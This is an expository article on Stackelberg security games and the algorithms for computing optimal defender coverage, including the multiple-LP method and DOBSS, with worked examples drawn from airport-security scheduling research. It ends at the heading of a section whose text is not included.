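# Stackelberg security games and the algorithms that compute optimal coverage

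## The game: a defender who commits and an attacker who observes

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender with too few guards to protect every target and an attacker who can study the guards before striking. The defender moves first and commits to a randomised protection plan. The attacker learns the probabilities in that plan, but not the guards' actual assignment on a given day, and then attacks the target with the highest expected payoff for the attacker. Solving the game means finding the plan that leaves the defender best off after the attacker responds.

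Airport police, air marshals and coast guards all face this kind of problem. An attacker who observes a fixed patrol schedule can plan around it, so the defender wants to be unpredictable. Uniform randomness works poorly because it protects a target of little value as much as one where an attack could kill people. Game-theoretic methods take estimates of how much each side values each outcome and compute the probability with which the defender should protect each target.

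### Targets, resources and payoffs

A *target* is something the attacker can attack and the defender can protect, such as an airport terminal or a flight. A *resource* is a unit of protection that the defender assigns, such as a patrol or a canine team. A *pure strategy* for the defender is a complete assignment of resources, and a pure strategy for the attacker is a choice of one target. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies.

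The *coverage vector* c lists, for each target t, the probability cₜ that the defender protects it. Suppose a defender with two resources and three targets covers targets 1 and 2 on half the days and targets 2 and 3 on the other half. The coverage vector is then (0.5, 1, 0.5).

Four payoffs belong to each target. An attack on t gives the defender Dᶜ(t) if a resource covers t and Dᵘ(t) if none does, and it gives the attacker Aᶜ(t) or Aᵘ(t) in the same two cases. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, assume that protection helps the defender and hurts the attacker at every target, so that Dᶜ(t) > Dᵘ(t) and Aᵘ(t) > Aᶜ(t). Under coverage c, the two sides' expected payoffs from an attack on t are

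D(t, c) = cₜ · Dᶜ(t) + (1 − cₜ) · Dᵘ(t)

A(t, c) = cₜ · Aᶜ(t) + (1 − cₜ) · Aᵘ(t)

*Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which the defender gets 5 if the attacked target is covered and −20 if it is uncovered, while the attacker gets −10 and 30 respectively. If the defender covers the target with probability one half, the defender's expected payoff is −7.5 and the attacker's is 10. Raising that probability to three quarters cuts the attacker's expected payoff to zero.

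These formulas rest on the strong simplifying assumption that payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether that target is protected. A patrol at one terminal does not protect the terminal next door, a second patrol at the same terminal adds nothing to the first, and the attacker strikes a single target. Under this assumption, the coverage vector contains everything about the defender's mixed strategy that affects either side's payoff, however many assignments the strategy randomizes over.

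The two sides' interests need not be exact opposites. An attacker cares about the cost of mounting an attack and the attack's propaganda value, as Korzhyk and colleagues note, but these may matter little to the defender. A switch from one target to another can therefore leave both sides better off.

For a given coverage vector, the *attack set* is the set of targets that give the attacker the highest expected payoff. The attacker does not need to randomise among them, because the expected payoff from randomising is an average of the targets' payoffs and cannot exceed the highest one.

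A small game with four targets and one resource makes these definitions concrete.

| Target | Attacker's payoff if uncovered | Defender's payoff if uncovered | Both payoffs if covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | −9 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker values target 1 most, but the defender would lose most from an attack on target 2. If the defender guards target 1 for certain, the attacker goes to target 2 and the defender gets −9. If the defender guards any other target for certain, the attacker goes to target 1 and the defender gets −6. Under uniform coverage, each target is guarded with probability 1/4, and the attacker's expected payoffs from targets 1 to 4 are 7.5, 6, 3.75 and 1.5. He therefore attacks target 1, and the defender's expected payoff is three quarters of −6, or −4.5.

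Uniform coverage looks wasteful because this attacker would not choose target 4 even if it were unguarded. Moving target 4's quarter to target 1 gives the coverage vector (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0). The attacker now expects 5 at target 1 and 6 at target 2, so he switches to target 2, and the defender's payoff falls to −6.75. The defender has to anticipate such switches, which requires optimising over all targets at once.

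### What commitment is worth

A defender can benefit from showing its plan to an enemy. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) demonstrates this with a game that has two rows and two columns. The leader, who corresponds to the defender, chooses a row, and the follower chooses a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
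|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Row 2 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Suppose first that both players move at the same time. Row 1 gives the leader a higher payoff than row 2 in either column, so the leader plays it. The follower can work this out and plays column 1, so the leader gets 2. These choices form the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

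If the leader commits to row 2 and the follower can see it, the follower picks column 2 to get 2 instead of 0, and the leader gets 3. The other row would give the leader a higher payoff against either column, but committing to row 2 changes which column the follower picks.

A mixed commitment does better still. If the leader plays each row with probability one half, the follower expects 0.5 from column 1 and 1 from column 2. He again picks column 2, and the leader averages 3.5. Now let p be the probability of row 1. The follower expects p from column 1 and 2(1 − p) from column 2, so he picks column 2 as long as p is at most 2/3. The leader then expects 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which grows with p, so the best commitment is p = 2/3, which earns 11/3, or about 3.67. If p is above 2/3, the follower switches to column 1 and the leader gets at most 2.

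The benefit of commitment depends on the freedom to randomise. A player who must announce a definite move in rock-paper-scissors always loses. Committing to a mixed strategy never leaves the leader worse off than in a Nash equilibrium, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. This is because the leader can always commit to its equilibrium strategy. The follower's equilibrium reply is then still a best reply, so he either makes it or chooses another that is at least as good for the leader. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved more broadly that, taken as a set, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those from Nash equilibria and from correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal coordinates the players.

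The leader gains nothing from committing in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The gain can be large when the aim is deterrence, as in an inspection game from Kroer (2022), *Lecture Note 16*. The inspector loses 1 if he inspects an honest party, 6 if he inspects a cheat, and 10 if he doesn't inspect a cheat. The other party gains 1 by cheating without being inspected, loses 9 by cheating when inspected, and gets 0 by being honest in either case.

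In simultaneous play, the inspector inspects with probability 1/10, the other party cheats with probability 1/5, and the inspector's expected payoff is −2. If the inspector can commit, he announces the same inspection rate of 1/10. The other party is then indifferent between cheating and honesty, and if he chooses honesty, the inspector's expected payoff rises to −0.1. Commitment keeps the inspector from stopping inspections when he expects no cheating. Without it, he would stop, and the other party would then gain by cheating, so some cheating has to persist.

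### The strong Stackelberg equilibrium

In both of these games, the best commitment leaves the follower indifferent between two replies. This is typical, because the leader shifts its strategy in the profitable direction until going any further would change the follower's reply. A definition of the solution therefore needs a rule for breaking ties.

The standard solution is the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* (SSE). It consists of a commitment by the defender and a response rule that names the attacker's reply to every possible commitment, including those the defender does not make. The pair must meet three conditions:

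1. The defender commits optimally: given the response rule, no other commitment would bring a higher payoff.
2. The attacker responds optimally: whatever the commitment, his reply lies in the attack set.
3. Ties go the defender's way: whatever the commitment, the attacker picks the target in the attack set that is best for the defender.

Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the attacker needs to know only the coverage probabilities and his own payoffs. The defender needs to know both players' payoffs, because she has to predict the attacker's response to each plan she considers.

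The *weak* form of the equilibrium reverses the third condition, so the attacker breaks every tie in the way that is worst for the defender. This assumption is more cautious, but a weak equilibrium may not exist. In Kroer's inspection game, an inspection rate of exactly 1/10 would now lead the other party to cheat, at an expected cost to the inspector of 9.6. Any rate above 1/10 deters cheating, and the inspector's expected cost is then equal to the rate. The inspector can always reduce this cost by moving the rate closer to 1/10, but a rate of exactly 1/10 fails to deter cheating, so no best commitment exists.

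An SSE exists in every finite game. For each target, the coverage vectors that put it in the attack set form a closed set, one that includes its boundary. The defender's payoff from an attack on that target varies continuously over this set, so it reaches a maximum unless the set is empty. The largest of these maxima across all targets gives the equilibrium. The argument fails under the pessimistic rule because the defender's payoff can drop at the boundary points where ties occur.

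The third condition does not require goodwill from the attacker, because the defender can usually turn the tie into a strict preference by shifting her commitment a tiny amount. In the game with rows and columns, the leader can play row 1 with probability 0.66 instead of 2/3. The follower then strictly prefers column 2, by 0.68 to 0.66, and the leader earns 3.66, just under 11/3.

In a security game, the defender does the same by slightly lowering coverage of the target where she would rather face the attack. With coverage (0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15) in the four-target example, the attacker expects 6 from either target 1 or target 2, while the defender expects −3.6 from an attack on target 1 and −6.75 from one on target 2. If she lowers target 1's coverage to 0.39, the attacker expects 6.1 there and strictly prefers it. The defender's payoff falls by 0.06 to −3.66, but she no longer depends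 on how the attacker breaks the tie.

Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) worked out the limits of this device in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*. It can fail when resources must follow *schedules*, sets of targets that one resource covers together, such as an outbound and a return flight. In one example, a single resource covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone. A successful attack on targets 1, 2 and 3 earns the attacker 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and a failed one loses him the same amount. If the resource covers those three targets with probability x, his expected payoffs from attacking them are 1 − 2x, 2(1 − 2x) and 3(1 − 2x).

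At x = 1/2 these three payoffs are all zero, and target 4 is worth less. In the SSE the attacker chooses target 2, where the defender gets 100 for stopping the attack and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 50. But no commitment makes the attacker strictly prefer target 2. He prefers target 3 when x is just below 1/2 and target 1 when it is just above, and in both cases the defender gets roughly zero.

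Guo and colleagues propose an alternative, the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender counts only on replies that she can bring about with a small shift in strategy. Here she sets x to 9/14, which steers the attack to target 4 and secures her about 8.8. They also proved that the ordinary SSE is safe if the defender may use any part of a schedule on its own and the attacked target has some coverage to remove. Games without schedules always meet the first condition.

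How often the problem arises depends on how tightly the schedules constrain the defender. Guo and colleagues generated random games in ten settings, with 400 to 800 targets, three or five resources, and 18 to 30 schedules of 24 to 42 targets each. Depending on the setting, the defender's SSE payoff was higher than she could induce in 18 to 38 per cent of the games, and a different commitment would have guaranteed her more in 4 to 14 per cent. These games are a hard case because they have so few schedules, all of them long and indivisible. They are closer to a patrol boat on a fixed route than to a dog team that can go to any terminal.

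### Where the model came from

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the leader-follower model in his 1934 book *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* to analyse competing firms and the advantage of moving first. Its use in security has a separate origin in inspection games, which began with the study of arms control and disarmament in the 1960s, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002). In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) let the inspector announce his mixed strategy in advance, which put him in the same position as the defender in a security game.

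In *On generalized Stackelberg strategies* (1978), Leitmann considered a follower with several equally good replies. His generalised strategy limits the leader's losses whichever of those replies the follower picks, much like the weak form. Breton and colleagues later introduced the names "strong" and "weak". Von Stengel and Zamir's analysis of commitment to mixed strategies then gave the security applications a theoretical basis.

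The practical motivation came from Los Angeles International Airport, which then served 60 to 70 million passengers a year. Pita, Jain and colleagues report in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that the airport police asked where and when to set up vehicle checkpoints on inbound roads, and which terminals to assign to the available canine teams. The police had too few officers to cover everything, and would-be attackers could watch their routines over time. In *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) stress that the police themselves asked for randomisation. The resulting system, ARMOR, began scheduling checkpoints in August 2007.

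To produce a schedule, a computer has to find the optimal commitment, and the algorithms for this rely on two standard kinds of optimisation problem. A *linear program* (LP) maximises a linear function under linear constraints, and known methods solve it in time that grows only polynomially with its size. A *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP) also requires some variables to be whole numbers. This makes it NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every instance in polynomial time.

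## The baseline method: one linear program for each possible attack

In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published the standard method for computing an optimal commitment in *Computing the optimal strategy to commit to*. Optimizing the defender's payoff is difficult because it can jump when a small change in her plan sends the attacker to a different target. But if the attacked target stays fixed, her payoff is a linear function of her probabilities. For each target, the method therefore finds the best commitment under which the attacker is willing to attack that target, then keeps the best of these commitments.

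### The linear program for one target

Let pᵢ be the probability that the defender uses assignment i. Let D(i, t) and A(i, t) be the defender's and the attacker's payoffs when she uses assignment i and he attacks target t. These numbers form the payoff table of the game, with one row for each assignment and one column for each target. The program for a chosen target t* is

maximise Σᵢ pᵢ · D(i, t*)

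subject to Σᵢ pᵢ · A(i, t*) ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ · A(i, t) for every target t,

Σᵢ pᵢ = 1, and pᵢ ≥ 0 for every assignment i.

Each program maximises the defender's expected payoff from an attack on t*. The first constraint puts t* in the attack set, and the others make the pᵢ a probability distribution. A program is infeasible if no commitment makes t* a best response for the attacker. At least one program is always feasible, because under any commitment some target maximises the attacker's expected payoff.

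To see that the method is correct, suppose the program for t* has the highest maximum. Its solution puts t* in the attack set, and the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, so she gets at least that value. No other commitment can give her more. For any commitment, the attacker strikes some target t in the attack set, so the commitment satisfies the constraints of the program for t. Her payoff is therefore at most that program's maximum, which is no higher than the maximum for t*.

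*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) illustrates the method geometrically with a three-by-three game. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The follower earns 1 for matching the leader's row and nothing otherwise, so he picks the column with the same number as her most probable row. Her mixed strategies form a triangle whose corners are the three rows, and his replies divide it into three regions with straight edges. Each linear program searches one region. In the region for column 1, the leader does best when row 2 is as likely as possible without being more likely than row 1, so she plays each half the time and earns 2. For column 2, she does best by playing each row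 with probability 1/3, which earns her 2/3. For column 3, she plays row 3 for certain and earns 1. The method keeps the solution for column 1 because it gives her the highest payoff.

With X assignments and n targets, the method solves n programs, each with X variables and about n constraints, plus the requirement that probabilities be nonnegative. Its running time is therefore polynomial in the size of the payoff table, counting the digits of the payoffs. By contrast, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, note that finding the best Nash equilibrium is NP-hard even with two players. Letchford and colleagues point out that linear programming is the simplest tool one can hope for here, because the optimal commitment in a zero-sum game is a minimax strategy, which minimizes the opponent's best attainable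 payoff, and computing such strategies is equivalent to linear programming.

### The four-target game solved

In the four-target example there is one resource, so there are four assignments and pᵢ is simply the coverage of target i. The program for target 1 is

maximise −6(1 − p₁)

subject to 10(1 − p₁) ≥ 8(1 − p₂), 10(1 − p₁) ≥ 5(1 − p₃), 10(1 − p₁) ≥ 2(1 − p₄),

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ = 1, and no pᵢ below zero.

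The objective rises with p₁, so the solution puts as much coverage on target 1 as the constraints allow. If v is the attacker's expected payoff there, then p₁ = 1 − v/10. To keep targets 2 and 3 from being worth more than v, the defender needs p₂ ≥ 1 − v/8 and p₃ ≥ 1 − v/5. Target 4 is never worth more than 2, so it needs no coverage while v is at least 2. Coverage of the first three targets therefore totals at least 3 − 0.425v. The defender has one resource, so this total cannot exceed 1, and v must be at least 80/17, or about 4.71.

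| Target attacked | Coverage of targets 1 to 4 | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/17, 7/17, 1/17, 0 | −2.82 |
| 2 | 9/17, 7/17, 1/17, 0 | −5.29 |
| 3 | 9/17, 7/17, 1/17, 0 | −3.76 |
| 4 | infeasible | none |

The first three programs return the same coverage because each maximises the coverage of its own target. This lowers the attacker's best payoff to its minimum of 80/17, which only one coverage vector achieves. The defender's payoff differs between the programs because the attack falls on a different target in each. The program for target 4 has no solution. Attacking target 4 gives the attacker at most 2, so to make it a best response, the defender would have to cover the first three targets with probabilities of at least 0.8, 0.75 and 0.6, which takes 2.15 resources, more than the defender has.

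The defender therefore earns −2.82 from the optimal commitment, compared with −4.5 under uniform coverage. The attacker is indifferent between targets 1, 2 and 3, and the −2.82 assumes that he attacks target 1. As before, she can guarantee almost the same payoff by covering target 1 slightly less.

### Merging the programs

*Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) shows that the separate programs can be combined into a single larger one. The larger program has a variable for every pair of an assignment and a target. The variables for each target form a block with its own copy of the constraints, and the blocks are linked only by the requirement that all the probabilities sum to 1. A solution can spread probability over several blocks, but there is always an optimal solution that uses only one. This is because moving all the probability into the block with the highest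 defender payoff per unit of probability keeps that block's constraints satisfied and cannot lower the defender's total payoff.

The merged program can also be interpreted as a game in which the leader draws a pair of actions at random, plays one and recommends the other to the follower. The constraints ensure that he gains nothing by disobeying. If they also ensured that she gains nothing by deviating, the solution would be a correlated equilibrium. Adding a requirement can never raise the maximum, which gives a short proof of von Stengel and Zamir's result that commitment is worth at least as much to the leader as any correlated equilibrium.

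Conitzer and Korzhyk timed both versions on games with 50 strategies per player, generating 50 games from each of several families. The merged program was generally much faster, and was slower only on random zero-sum games. In preliminary tests on larger games it scaled less well, they suspected because it used more memory.

### Too many assignments

Running time that is polynomial in the size of the payoff table is little help when the table is enormous. If a defender has m identical resources and n targets, and each resource protects one target, there are "n choose m" possible assignments, the number of ways to pick m targets out of n. Three resources and ten targets give 120 assignments, and five resources and twenty targets give 15,504. At Los Angeles airport, the designers could still list all of the roughly 800 ways to assign canine teams to terminals. Kiekintveld and colleagues calculate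 that 10 resources and 100 targets give 1.7 × 10¹³ assignments.

Each of the 100 linear programs would then have 1.7 × 10¹³ variables. Storing one eight-byte number for each assignment would take about 138 terabytes. Yet a complete description of the game needs only 400 payoffs, four for each target, and the number of resources. The programs are so large because they treat assignments as unrelated variables, even when two assignments protect almost the same targets. ERASER, a later algorithm, avoids this by working directly with coverage probabilities.

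### Several attacker types

The payoff table also grows when the defender does not know which kind of attacker she faces. In a *Bayesian Stackelberg game*, the attacker has one of several *types*, each with its own payoffs. A thief and a terrorist, for instance, could rank the same targets differently. The defender knows the probability of each type but has to commit before learning the attacker's type.

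The linear programs are written for a single attacker. The *Harsanyi transformation* creates one by combining all the types into an artificial attacker whose actions are complete plans, each stating what every type would do. *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2007) gives an example with two houses and two types of robber, a and b. Only one robber actually appears, but each action of the combined robber specifies a house for both types, which gives four actions: both rob house 1, both rob house 2, a robs house 1 and b robs house 2, or the reverse.

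The payoff from a plan is the average of the types' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose type a appears with probability α, and the patrol visits house 1 first and is sure to catch a robber there. The patrol gets 0.5 for catching type a and 0.6 for catching type b, so the plan in which both rob house 1 gives it 0.5α + 0.6(1 − α). With L types, assignment i and a plan in which type l attacks target tₗ, the general formulas are

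D(i, plan) = Σₗ πₗ · Dₗ(i, tₗ)

A(i, plan) = Σₗ πₗ · Aₗ(i, tₗ)

where πₗ is the probability of type l and Dₗ and Aₗ are the payoffs when that type attacks.

This averaging does not change the players' optimal choices. If a type with positive probability could do better by attacking another target, changing that type's entry in the plan would raise the combined attacker's payoff. A plan is therefore optimal for the combined attacker exactly when every such type makes a best response, and an optimal commitment in the transformed game is also optimal in the original one.

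The method is slow because the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of attacker types. If each of L types has Q actions, the transformed table has Q^L columns, so the method must solve Q^L linear programs with about Q^L constraints each. With four targets and ten attacker types, there are 1,048,576 programs, each with over a million constraints.

In *Playing Games for Security*, Paruchuri and colleagues measured how quickly this method becomes impractical. Their test game had a patrol visiting two houses in a chosen order and a robber picking one house, and they averaged running times over 20 random versions of each setting. With two houses and 14 robber types, the method needed about 1,000 seconds on a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4. Within 30 minutes, it could handle no more than seven types with three houses, or five types with four houses. These times exclude the transformation itself.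 Even a computer a thousand times faster could handle only two or three more types with four houses, because each extra type quadruples both the number of programs and the number of constraints in each, which increases the work at least sixteenfold.

Most of these programs are infeasible, as the two-house game shows. The patrol has only two routes, so its mixed strategy is a single number between 0 and 1. As that number rises, each robber type changes its preferred house at most once. Fourteen types therefore divide the range into at most 15 intervals, within which every type's choice is fixed. Apart from ties, at most 15 plans can be best responses, but the method solves 2¹⁴ = 16,384 programs.

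Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, prove a general bound of this kind. For a single attacker with L types and Q actions each, and a defender with X assignments, the number of plans that can be best responses is at most of the order of L^X · Q^(2X). When X is fixed, this bound grows polynomially with L, and an algorithm can list the relevant plans by moving from one region of the defender's strategies to its neighbours. Because X appears in the exponent, the bound is useful for a patrol with two routes but far too large to help with an airport that has 800 assignments.

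### Why several types are hard

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the optimal commitment against several attacker types is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no method can do it in time polynomial in the size of the game before the Harsanyi transformation. The difficulty comes from uncertainty about the attacker. Kroer notes that the linear programming approach extends easily if only the defender has several possible types.

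Even approximating the optimum is hard in the worst case. Letchford and colleagues considered games with τ follower types in which the leader's payoffs are never negative. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee the leader a payoff within a factor of τ^(1−ε) of the optimum, for any constant ε > 0. This holds even if the follower has just two actions.

The proof translates a known hard problem into a game. An *independent set* in a network is a group of nodes with no link between any two of them, and finding the largest one is hard even approximately. Take a network with N nodes. Each node becomes both an action for the leader and a follower type, and all types are equally likely. The follower chooses between actions A and B, and the leader gets 1 if he picks A and 0 if he picks B. The payoffs of the type belonging to node v are as follows:

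- Action A gives him N if the leader plays node v, and 0 otherwise.
- Action B gives him 1 + N² if the leader plays a neighbour of v, and 1 otherwise.

Given an independent set of k nodes, the leader can play each of them with probability 1/k. Every type in the set expects N/k from A, which is at least 1, and exactly 1 from B because the leader never plays a neighbouring node, so all k types choose A. Conversely, a type chooses A only if the leader plays that type's node with probability at least 1/N. Each neighbouring type then expects at least 1 + N from B, which is more than N, the most it could get from A. Two neighbouring types therefore never both choose A, so the types that choose A form an independent set.

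In a chain of three nodes, for example, the leader plays each end half the time. The two end types expect 1.5 from A and 1 from B, while the middle type expects 0 from A and 10 from B. The leader gets 2/3 because the largest independent set, the two ends, contains two of the three nodes. Her best payoff is always the size of that set divided by N, so a good approximation for the game would give an equally good one for the network problem.

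A simple method comes close to this limit. It solves the game separately for each type, tests each resulting commitment against the whole mixture of types, and keeps the best. A commitment designed for one type does at least as well against that type as the overall optimum does, so the method guarantees at least 1/τ of the optimal payoff, which is only a tenth when there are ten types.

The games in the proof are not security games, since the leader's action affects her payoff only through the follower's reply. The result therefore does not by itself rule out better approximations for security games. Letchford and colleagues see the result as some justification for mixed-integer programs, which can be slow in the worst case but return an exact optimum. DOBSS, the algorithm behind the Los Angeles system, is one such program.

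## DOBSS: one integer program for several attacker types

DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver) computes the optimal commitment against several attacker types with a single mixed-integer linear program. Paruchuri and colleagues presented it in *Playing Games for Security*. The multiple-LP method solves a separate program for every combination of targets that the types might attack. DOBSS instead represents each type's choice of target with variables inside one program, and constraints ensure that the choice is a best response. The size of the program therefore grows in proportion to the number of types, although the number of combinations still grows exponentially.

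A game with two targets and one resource shows why the types have to stay separate. An attack on a covered target gives everyone 0, and an attack on an uncovered target gives the defender −4. The two attacker types value the targets differently.

| Type | Probability | Payoff at target 1 if uncovered | Payoff at target 2 if uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 4 |

The defender could simplify the problem by replacing the two types with one average attacker, who gets 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 at target 1 and 1.9 at target 2. He attacks target 1 as long as its coverage is at most 0.62. The defender would then cover target 1 with probability 0.62 and target 2 with probability 0.38, and expect a payoff of −4 × 0.38 = −1.52.

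But no such attacker exists. Type A does attack target 1, but type B attacks target 2, which is uncovered 62 per cent of the time. The defender's true payoff is 0.7 × (−1.52) + 0.3 × (−2.48), or about −1.81, and the solution below gives her a higher one. The shortcut fails because it assumes that both types attack the same target. The Harsanyi transformation also averages payoffs, but over complete plans, including those in which the types attack different targets. DOBSS allows for all these plans without listing them.

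### Turning the attacker's choice into constraints

Suppose first that there is only one type and that the defender has fixed the probability pᵢ of each assignment i. An attack on target t then earns the attacker, on average,

V(t) = Σᵢ pᵢ · A(i, t)

Let q(t) be the probability that he attacks t. His best response solves the linear program

maximise Σₜ q(t) · V(t)

subject to Σₜ q(t) = 1, and q(t) ≥ 0 for every target t.

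The answer is simple: he puts all the probability on a target with the highest V(t). But the defender's program cannot contain a second maximisation, so DOBSS needs to express this answer as constraints. Linear programming offers a standard way to do so. Every linear program has a companion called its *dual*, and if one of the two has an optimal solution, so does the other, with the same value. Here the dual has a single variable, a:

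minimise a

subject to a ≥ V(t) for every target t.

The smallest number that is at least as large as every V(t) is the largest V(t), so at the optimum a is the best payoff the attacker can get. If q and a satisfy the constraints of their respective programs, both are optimal exactly when

q(t) · (a − V(t)) = 0 for every target t.

This condition, called *complementary slackness*, means that the attacker puts probability only on targets worth a to him. Since the q(t) sum to 1, adding the equations over all targets gives a − Σₜ q(t) · V(t) = 0. The attacker's expected payoff is therefore a, and no target is worth more than a, so q is a best response.

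The condition still contains a product of variables. DOBSS removes it by considering only pure strategies for the attacker, so that q(t) is 1 for the target he attacks and 0 for every other. This costs him nothing, since he never needs to randomise. Complementary slackness then becomes

0 ≤ a − V(t) ≤ (1 − q(t)) · M for every target t,

where M is a large constant. The left-hand inequality ensures that no target is worth more than a. If the attacker chooses t, the right-hand side is zero and the two inequalities together force V(t) to equal a. If he does not choose t, the right-hand side is M, and t may be worth less than a by any amount up to M.

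Now the defender's probabilities become variables too, and her program maximises

Σᵢ Σₜ D(i, t) · pᵢ · q(t)

subject to these constraints and the requirement that the pᵢ form a probability distribution. Because the maximisation covers both p and q, it settles any tie between targets in the defender's favour, as the strong Stackelberg equilibrium requires. The remaining difficulty is the product pᵢ · q(t) in the objective, which makes the program quadratic and in general non-convex. The multiple-LP method has no such product because it fixes the attacked target before solving each program.

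### Adding the other types

With several types, DOBSS gives each type l its own choice variables qₗ(t), its own best payoff aₗ and its own copy of the best-response constraints. All types share the defender's probabilities pᵢ. The program is now

maximise Σₗ πₗ Σᵢ Σₜ Dₗ(i, t) · pᵢ · qₗ(t)

subject to Σᵢ pᵢ = 1, and pᵢ ≥ 0 for every assignment i,

Σₜ qₗ(t) = 1, and qₗ(t) is 0 or 1, for every type l and target t,

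0 ≤ aₗ − Σᵢ pᵢ · Aₗ(i, t) ≤ (1 − qₗ(t)) · M for every type l and target t.

Paruchuri and colleagues proved that this program has the same optimum as the one-type program applied to the Harsanyi game. In any solution, let tₗ be the target that type l attacks. Together, these targets form one plan for the combined attacker. The defender's payoff is the same in both programs, because her payoff from a plan in the Harsanyi game is by definition Σₗ πₗ · Dₗ(i, tₗ). The plan is also a best response for the combined attacker, because it is worth Σₗ πₗ · aₗ to him and no target is worth more than aₗ to type l.

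The converse also holds because, as the previous section showed, an optimal plan for the combined attacker is a best response for every type that has positive probability. The types can be handled separately because only one of them appears, and his payoff does not depend on what the others would have done.

### Removing the product

The last step replaces each product with a new variable:

zₗ(i, t) = pᵢ · qₗ(t)

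For each type, these variables form a table with one row per assignment and one column per target. The column for the attacked target contains the defender's probabilities, and every other column contains zeros. The rows therefore add up to the pᵢ, which no longer need variables of their own. DOBSS is the resulting program:

maximise Σₗ πₗ Σᵢ Σₜ Dₗ(i, t) · zₗ(i, t)

subject to the following constraints for every type l:

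1. Σᵢ Σₜ zₗ(i, t) = 1. The entries of the table sum to 1.
2. Σₜ zₗ(i, t) ≤ 1 for every assignment i. No assignment has a probability above 1.
3. qₗ(t) ≤ Σᵢ zₗ(i, t) ≤ 1 for every target t. The column for the attacked target must total 1.
4. Σₜ qₗ(t) = 1. The type attacks exactly one target.
5. 0 ≤ aₗ − Σᵢ Aₗ(i, t) · (Σₕ zₗ(i, h)) ≤ (1 − qₗ(t)) · M for every target t. The attacked target is a best response. The inner sum runs over all targets h and gives the probability of assignment i.
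6. Σₜ zₗ(i, t) = Σₜ z₁(i, t) for every assignment i. The row totals match those of type 1, so every type faces the same commitment.
7. Each zₗ(i, t) lies between 0 and 1, each qₗ(t) is 0 or 1, and aₗ can be any number.

Without the sixth constraint, the defender could choose a different commitment for each type, even though she doesn't know which type will appear. In the two-target game, she would cover target 1 with probability 0.8 against type A and 0.2 against type B, for an apparent payoff of −0.8 that no single commitment can achieve.

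Paruchuri and colleagues show that the substitution adds no solutions in which z is not a product of p and q. For each type, exactly one qₗ(t) equals 1, so the column for that target totals 1. The whole table also totals 1, so every other column is zero. Each entry in the remaining column then equals its row total, pᵢ, which is the same for all types. Every entry therefore equals pᵢ · qₗ(t), and the objective has the same value as before. Conversely, multiplying p and q from any solution of the quadratic program gives a valid table.

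This argument depends on the qₗ(t) being whole numbers. If a type could split its attack evenly between two targets, its table could spread probability over two columns in a way that matches no real pair of strategies. This possibility affects how fast a solver can find the optimum.

### The size of the program and the search for a solution

With X assignments, L types and Q targets for each type, DOBSS has XQL continuous variables z, QL binary variables q, and one variable aₗ per type. Paruchuri and colleagues count 4QL + 2XL + 2L constraints. A game with one resource, four targets and ten types has 160 z variables, 40 binary variables and 260 constraints. The multiple-LP method requires solving 1,048,576 linear programs for the same game.

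DOBSS still has to choose among the same 1,048,576 combinations of targets. A solver does this by *branch and bound*. It first solves the *relaxation*, a linear program in which each qₗ(t) may be any number between 0 and 1. The relaxation's optimal value is an upper bound on what the defender can get. If some qₗ(t) is fractional, the solver splits the problem into one branch with qₗ(t) = 1 and another with qₗ(t) = 0, and solves a relaxation for each. The solver can abandon a branch that is infeasible or whose bound is no better than the best complete solution so far.

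In the worst case, the bounds eliminate none of the Q^L combinations and the search reaches them all. Paruchuri and colleagues estimate the work by multiplying the number of linear programs by the size of each. The result is on the order of Q^L · XQL for DOBSS and Q^L · (X + Q^L) for the multiple-LP method. By this estimate, the worst case for DOBSS in the game with ten types is smaller by a factor of about 6,500, but it is still exponential in the number of types, which is unsurprising because the problem is NP-hard.

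This helps in practice because a branch can exclude many combinations at once. If no commitment makes type A attack target 2 while type B attacks target 1, a single infeasible linear program rules out every combination that contains this pair. Personnat and colleagues showed that most combinations are impossible in this way when the defender has few assignments.

### The two-target game solved

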